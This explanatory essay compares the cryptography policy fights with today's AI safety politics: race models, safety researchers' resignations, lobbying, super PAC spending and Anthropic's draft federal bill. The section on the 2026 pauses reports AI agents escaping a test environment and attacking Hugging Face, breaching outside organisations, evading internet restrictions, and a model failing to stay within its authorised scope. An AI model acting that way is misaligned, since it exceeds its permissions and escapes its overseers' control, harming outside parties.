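| Clipper, 1993–95 | No escrowed keys | Mostly opposed to escrow | Official adoption, commercial failure |
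| Export controls, to 2000 | Freer exports | Strongly in favour of freer exports | The critics won |

Researchers probably would have kept the freedom to publish even if no companies had been involved. They had universities willing to defend them, a sympathetic press and a plausible constitutional argument. Hellman also pointed out that academics who couldn't publish a paper would give 100 talks about it before submitting it. Once a result was out, the government had no practical way to recall it.

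Software was also easy to copy, but this mainly helped volunteers. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email. It spread around the world, and programmers in several countries improved it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann from 1993 and dropped the case in 1996. A company with shareholders and overseas customers could not risk such an investigation, so it still needed the law to change.

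The researchers therefore needed the companies' help most in the dispute over export controls. They had good technical arguments in the 1970s too, but lost the dispute over DES when the leading company compromised with the NSA. The comparison is imperfect because demand for encryption was much greater by the 1990s, but that demand affected policy largely through companies that could point to lost sales, by some estimates worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Without those companies, the export controls would probably have lasted well beyond 2000.

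Leung goes further and argues that researchers played a fairly minor role after the 1970s, as her model of their declining influence would predict. Her view fits the export dispute better than the dispute over Clipper, where Blaze and other cryptographers gave companies and legislators technical reasons to distrust escrow. Researchers and companies are also hard to separate, since the inventors of RSA had founded a company to sell it and had a commercial stake in the outcome.

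The state was also divided. A 1981 report for the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, argued that encryption policy should weigh both civilian benefits and national security. The NSA has to protect American communications as well as intercept foreign ones, and by the late 1990s it supported looser export controls (Landau, 2015, *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*). It had reason to, since a 1996 law required the armed forces to use commercial technology where they could. The agency may have changed its mind because the controls were failing, in which case its support was partly a result of the campaign. But military interest was also a reason to loosen controls. In 2020 the NSA admitted Diffie to its Hall of Honor (Bomgardner, *Non-Secret Encryption*).

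### A victory for less regulation

The cryptographers asked the government to stop restricting something that companies wanted to sell, so commercial interests worked in their favor. The NSA asked for limits to prevent severe harm, and it lost. The case shows that researchers can defeat a powerful security agency, but it provides little evidence about whether they can win safety rules that would cost companies money.

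The NSA's fears seem to have been exaggerated, at least at first. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and others adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, so it damaged intelligence less than he had feared. He now worries about poorly protected private systems and cites the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. Police have had more reason to complain since phones began to encrypt their contents by default.

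Hellman was right about the commercial need for encryption, but he is uneasy about how he reached his position. He recalls telling himself at the height of the dispute to forget about what was right, because he would never have more impact on society. Years later, he recognised the same reasoning in a documentary about the scientists who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He would still do most of what he did, but he resolved never to reason that way again.

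### What the NSA did in secret

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had continued to undermine encryption after losing the public argument. Its Bullrun programme aimed to defeat the encryption that protected ordinary internet traffic. The NSA used hacking, help from companies and cooperation with foreign agencies, and it tried to insert weaknesses into commercial products and standards.

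One of these weaknesses concerned the random numbers that encryption software uses to create keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is. An official American standard included a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that whoever designed the generator could have kept a secret way to predict its output, but it remained in the standard. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, the company founded by the inventors of the RSA system, $10 million to make the generator the default in one of the company's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

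Shumow and Ferguson, like Blaze, had a testable technical argument, and they published it without interference. But they could show only that a hidden weakness was possible, and the evidence of the NSA's intentions was classified. Customers had no obvious reason to complain, and a leading security company had been paid to use the generator.

Once the documents were public, companies again had a commercial reason to side with the researchers. Cisco and Verizon reported losing money because foreign customers no longer trusted them, and Apple, Google and Yahoo strengthened their encryption. When the FBI sought guaranteed access to encrypted devices, leading cryptographers published a paper in 2015 explaining why this would endanger everyone's security. Technology companies also lobbied against guaranteed access, and that October the White House decided not to seek a law requiring it.

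## How does commercial pressure act inside AI companies?

Companies helped the cryptographers because both wanted fewer restrictions. But a researcher who wants an AI company to slow down is asking it to give up revenue, and she often works there. Commercial pressure can affect her because she needs the company's computers, receives part of her pay in shares, and has managers who worry about losing customers to competitors if the company waits.

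### Computers and research staff

Training a leading model takes more computing power than almost any university can afford. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 (91.6%), universities made one, and the rest came from collaborations and other organisations. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone made 42. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the exact share depends on its judgement.

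Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who joined industry also rose, from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described the shift in *Science* in 2023, and Thompson said that academics were being priced out, according to MIT Sloan.

The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who join companies has since fallen. It peaked at 77% in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), an essay on Stanford HAI's data, and was 62.75% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number of new PhDs rose by 22% over those two years, and Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to universities. These figures are consistent with companies hiring about as many graduates in 2024 as in 2022, since 77% divided by 1.22 is 63%. They don't show how many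 experienced academics left for companies.

Leung predicted that innovation would move from researchers to firms. This has happened for the most capable models but not for research papers. Academics still wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for industry. Safety rules for frontier AI, however, mostly concern the most capable models. An academic who wants to study one may depend on the company that made it for access, grants or computing credits, which gives her a reason to be careful about criticising the company.

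Inside companies, safety researchers compete with their colleagues for chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. In the illustrative version, a company racing at full speed is assumed to use 50% of its compute for capability and 5% for safety. The trade-off itself is real, because a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a paying customer at the same time.

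### Pay and unvested shares

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest (become theirs) gradually, typically over about four years. Employees who resign early lose any shares that haven't vested. For example, if an engineer had $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years, she would give up $3 million by leaving after one. Shares also give employees a financial interest in the company's valuation, which delaying a release could reduce.

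Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back shares that former staff already owned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken any back, and it dropped the terms after they became public.

High pay can also make people more independent. Someone whose shares have vested may be rich enough to resign, and a competitor may compensate a specialist with scarce skills for what she gives up by leaving. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to a race towards AI that people might not be able to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, but nobody knows how many colleagues shared his doubts and stayed for the money.

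### Why a firm might ship anyway

A company may release a model without delay even if its managers take the danger seriously, because the company would bear only part of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model costs a firm 5 and reduces the chance of a harm of 1,000 by 2 percentage points. The delay prevents an expected harm of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, delaying saves it only 2, which is less than the cost of 5, so it releases the model.

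Much of that cost may come from customers switching to a competitor. If every competitor has to delay too, those customers have no one to switch to, and the cost might fall to 1. The firm then gains 2 by waiting and loses only 1, so it waits.

| Situation | Cost to the firm | Firm's gain from delay | Society's gain from delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm delays alone | 5 | 2 | 20 | Ships |
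| All competitors must delay | 1 | 2 | 20 | Waits |
| The firm delays alone but would bear 30% of the harm | 5 | 6 | 20 | Waits |

A firm in this position may sincerely ask the government for a rule that the firm would not adopt alone. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). That September Amodei publicly called for slower development, and the heads of other American AI companies voiced support.

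But the firm wants a common rule only if its own losses from the rule are small enough. If it would still lose 3 from a shared delay, it would oppose the rule even though society would gain 20. It might also support a bad rule that hurt smaller competitors more than itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that critics have warned of this. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

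A rule also has to cover the competitors that matter. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that America couldn't pause because China would not. If he is right about China, a rule that bound only American firms would still leave them with much of the competitive disadvantage that a firm faces when it pauses alone.

### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competing teams would cut safety to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

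A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. In a commercial race, e is roughly the share of the prize that a firm loses by coming second.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful competitor is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

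s = μ / (en)

or the team chooses complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Information changes the result. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If all the capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a close race produces a reckless winner. The formulas give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

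| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know neither their own skill nor their competitors'. If teams already know their own skill, learning their competitors' increases the danger in the top row but reduces it in the bottom row, where teams care less about losing and skill matters little. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some situations and keep it private in others.

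The model leaves out much of what happens between AI companies. In the model, each team makes one choice, a single winner takes the prize, and extra safety always slows a team down. Real companies release new AI systems every few months, watch one another and can change course.

### Later models and an experiment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold. That threshold rises steadily as safety research improves. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the safe pace out of self-interest. At levels of danger in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other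 to do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy can make the danger worse. A firm that hides its best AI model until release can build a larger lead before its competitor responds, so it has more to gain by secretly speeding up. The 2013 model gave a different result because its teams could use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also use information to check whether a competitor has slowed down, and start racing again if it hasn't.

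Monitoring can still backfire when firms suspect that a competitor might never stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, when trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop, which can prevent an early halt that both would have preferred. Early stopping works again only once detection is even faster.

Gan estimates the benefit of a common rule. In the main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that maximised the three companies' joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the others would slow only partway and much of the benefit would be lost.

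The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show how strong competition really is. In the model, delay helps mainly because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, going slower could simply mean more time exposed to dangerous AI models.

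Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum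 was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction.

An exploratory analysis of 338 participants in an experiment found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. There was weaker evidence that players who were behind took more risks. The results are consistent with the idea that competitors push one another to take dangerous risks, but the players risked only their own winnings and were not running companies.

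### Signs of pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company will use as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

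This closely matches the invented example, since a firm with a large lead loses few customers by waiting. The change can also be defended on grounds other than profit, because the world may end up less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one continues. But under the old policy, Anthropic's safety staff could argue for a pause by showing that safeguards were inadequate. Now they may also have to answer the claim that a competitor is too close behind for the company to pause.

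OpenAI has dissolved two teams that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that several safety researchers left AI companies in 2024 over concerns that release schedules were taking precedence. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI.

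A company can dissolve a team and move its work elsewhere, so a reorganisation alone is weak evidence of neglect. Leike's complaint about compute is stronger evidence, because he had led the team and named a specific resource it lacked.

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026, and Scripps News reported their reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She pointed out that users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and she worried that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided what it did.

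Hitzig described commercial pressure directly, but her main concern was manipulation and dependence, not the kind of catastrophe that laws such as SB 53 cover. Sharma's concerns were closer to catastrophic risk, but he was much less specific. His letter suggests a conflict between values and decisions but does not show that money caused it.

People who resign in protest are also unrepresentative. When Coxon left Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He stayed at Anthropic, and said he believed it was trying its best.

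### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

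Anthropic took similar steps after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. In an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI began a broader pause in September, covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It had not announced a restart by 7 October.

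OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

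These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes accept a real disadvantage while its competitors keep working, which is hard to explain if commercial pressure always decides what companies do. The researchers' influence is less clear. Staff who ran the tests on GPT-6.1 Astra produced the evidence against releasing it, so they probably affected that decision. But the training pauses followed security failures that would have alarmed executives even if no researcher had argued for caution. None of the pauses committed a company to pause again the next time.

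### Customers, liability and investors

Commercial pressure can also favor caution. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email and accounts wants the agent to do only what it has permission to do. Such a customer would consider the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra a serious defect, so OpenAI might have lost more by releasing the model than by shelving it. Safety researchers have the most commercial support when a danger threatens paying customers, and less when it threatens other people or when advertisers provide the money, as Hitzig feared they would at OpenAI.

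Liability makes a firm pay for more of the harm it does to strangers. In the invented example, a firm that had to pay for more than a quarter of the harm would choose to wait even if its competitors did not. But courts can't collect more than a company has, so if the firm were worth 100, it could pay for at most a tenth of a harm of 1,000. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model caused their losses. Fines for breaking safety rules have a smaller effect, and California's SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation.

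Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, and a company that offers shares to the public has to describe its main risks. If executives have told investors that a safeguard is in place, they take a legal risk by quietly removing it, and safety staff can point this out to the company's lawyers. But disclosure law doesn't require a company's products to be safe. A company can warn investors that its technology might cause a catastrophe and still build it, and investors who bought shares hoping for rapid growth may want it to.

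## How does company money act on AI legislation?

A company that wants an industry-wide rule still cares what the rule requires. It can pay lobbyists to argue over particular clauses, join trade associations, hire former officials or write a bill itself. Its executives and investors can also fund election campaigns. Safety researchers use most of these methods too, but they usually have less money, and much of it comes from AI companies and their staff.

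### Lobbyists, trade associations and lawsuits

In 2025 Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*. White House officials complained that the company had hired several people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic also employed policy staff who had worked for Republicans. Former officials know how a bill moves through Congress and which staff members to call, which helps a company whether it wants to strengthen a rule or weaken it.

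Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying and oppose a popular bill without doing so in their own names. One such group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the adoption figures are CCIA's own assumptions. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

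Companies can also sue to block AI laws. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

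Some bills fail without visible company money. A Utah bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, unseated a state senator four months later.

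### What changed in the state bills

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, divided both researchers and companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it and later co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

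| Bill | What its supporters among researchers wanted | What companies asked for | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down | Anthropic wanted no new regulator and fewer lawsuits before any harm occurred | Legislators made both changes, and the governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, California | Published safety plans, incident reports and outside assessment | OpenAI wanted credit for meeting federal or EU standards | Legislators removed an audit duty and let the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports |
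| RAISE Act, New York | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Industry groups opposed the bill that the legislature passed | The governor secured amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million |

The duties to publish information mostly survived, but companies won more of the disputes over who could check that information and what would happen if a developer was careless. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said he had changed SB 1047 to address Anthropic's concerns, so the company clearly influenced the text, although the bill still failed. The cause of the later changes is harder to establish. For example, New York's governor wanted her state's law to resemble California's, and would have had some reason to want that even without lobbying.

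A narrower bill can also win over people who sincerely objected to the earlier one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality" (AI News, *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*).

Legislators in one state can revive a clause that another state's legislators deleted. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, includes an audit requirement like the one California's legislators had dropped a year earlier. The companies split again in 2026 over a Massachusetts safety bill. Anthropic supported the state Senate's version, while OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

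The European Union adopted stricter rules under a different kind of commercial pressure. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI companies, had lobbied against strict rules. The final AI Act kept binding duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

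Independent experts, including Bengio, then led the drafting of a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Researchers had more say over the details of the European rules than American researchers had over RAISE, partly because legislators in Europe had already decided that there would be binding rules.

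### Federal preemption

A federal law that preempts state laws can set a ceiling, which stops states from being stricter, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. AI companies that sell nationwide have reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. But a ceiling also lets them focus their lobbying on Congress, where blocking a bill is enough to keep the rules as they are.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the ban "too blunt" in the *New York Times*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

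In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state rules for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

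Trahan announced in November that she would turn this ceiling into a floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. Her proposal moved away from what the trade associations wanted, and it came just after an election in which AI money had been unusually visible.

### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

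A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it does not give money to their campaigns or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, started in August 2025. It favours light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of raising a large fund, attacking candidates who wanted strict rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties.

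Public First, a rival network with donors linked to Anthropic, supports stricter rules. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group funded partly by OpenAI staff, also opposes Leading the Future.

| Network | Money | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Spent at least $54 million | At least 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress it backed won |
| Public First | Spent more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of the 17 candidates for Congress it backed won |
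| Guardrails Alliance | Raised about $742,000 by 30 June and spent at least $1 million on the elections | Two candidates it opposed, Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint, lost |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for the two large networks, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives Guardrails' spending. These figures are incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

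Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February 2026. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company's money went to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not pay for elections. Anthropic's executives and staff gave separately. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found, in federal filings up to June 2026, $1 million from Amodei to Public First and $2.2 million from five of his employees.

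Seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails more than $215,000, as Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Brockman and his wife had each given Leading the Future $12.5 million. They had planned to give another $25 million in total, but Brockman backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. If the objections persuaded him, they kept more than 100 times as much money out of the campaign as the seven donors gave Guardrails. He may also have been reacting to AI's growing unpopularity. Meta withdrew $25 million of its own political money that autumn without any known campaign by its employees.

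The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's spending may have decided the race, even though the other side spent more than twice as much. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

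Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, were among the candidates backed by Public First who won in November. Leading the Future helped Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida win his primary, and he kept his seat. But most of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost. Committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost, as did two other Republicans the network supported, Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Public First's Republican arm also backed several candidates who lost.

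These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its success rate would have been high even if it had spent nothing. As a hypothetical example, if 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight had a 50% chance, they would win 42 seats on average without any help. Democrats also did well across the country, taking majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, so pro-regulation Democrats who won might have done so without Public First, and Republicans who lost might have lost regardless of spending.

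Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, which would have been the most informative about whether the money affected results. Even in those races, measuring the effect would require comparing similar candidates with and without support, because committees choose whom to fund partly by who looks likely to win.

Campaign money can influence legislators even when it doesn't change an election result. A member of Congress who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill. But by November AI was so unpopular that supporting the industry was also risky. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Leading the Future also could not rely on the candidates it backed. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's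 governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Blocking regulation takes less political support than passing it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a network that persuades 41 senators can stop one. Supporters of regulation have to win over both chambers and the president, who can veto the bill.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The company confirmed the draft and described it as a version of the "Advanced AI Framework" it had published in June. The framework's rules applied only to developers that built very large models and either had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

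These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular reviews by independent evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department but could certify themselves.

Under the draft bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk of the specified kinds would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. To halt the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft barred every other federal agency from halting a model independently.

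The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the department would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would meet the test, because the draft requires the risk to be "present or impending".

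The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

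The draft would also displace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability for harm. The most disputed passage concerned a state's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether by statute, court order or other means. The draft listed this power among those that states would lose, but a drafting error left the list unconnected to the clause that displaces state law, so the draft, read literally, left the power with the states. Wiblin and Calvin both thought Anthropic had meant to remove it.

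Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reproduced in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but he conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He noted that the harm thresholds came from California law and that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers. The draft also went beyond earlier proposals by letting a court halt a model that a company uses only internally.

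Anthropic had reasons to distrust the executive branch. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers that a hostile president could misuse.

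Fear of misuse can justify making the Commerce Department persuade a judge, but it does not explain why states should lose their power too, since the president does not control California's government. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court, which would keep the judge as a check without letting one federal official alone decide whether to bring a case. The same fear does not explain why evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock expected that, without licences, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

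The draft also seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier position. Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) that in June the company had urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Bores and others argued that the draft fell short of Anthropic's framework and so, by the company's own standard, should not have blocked state laws.

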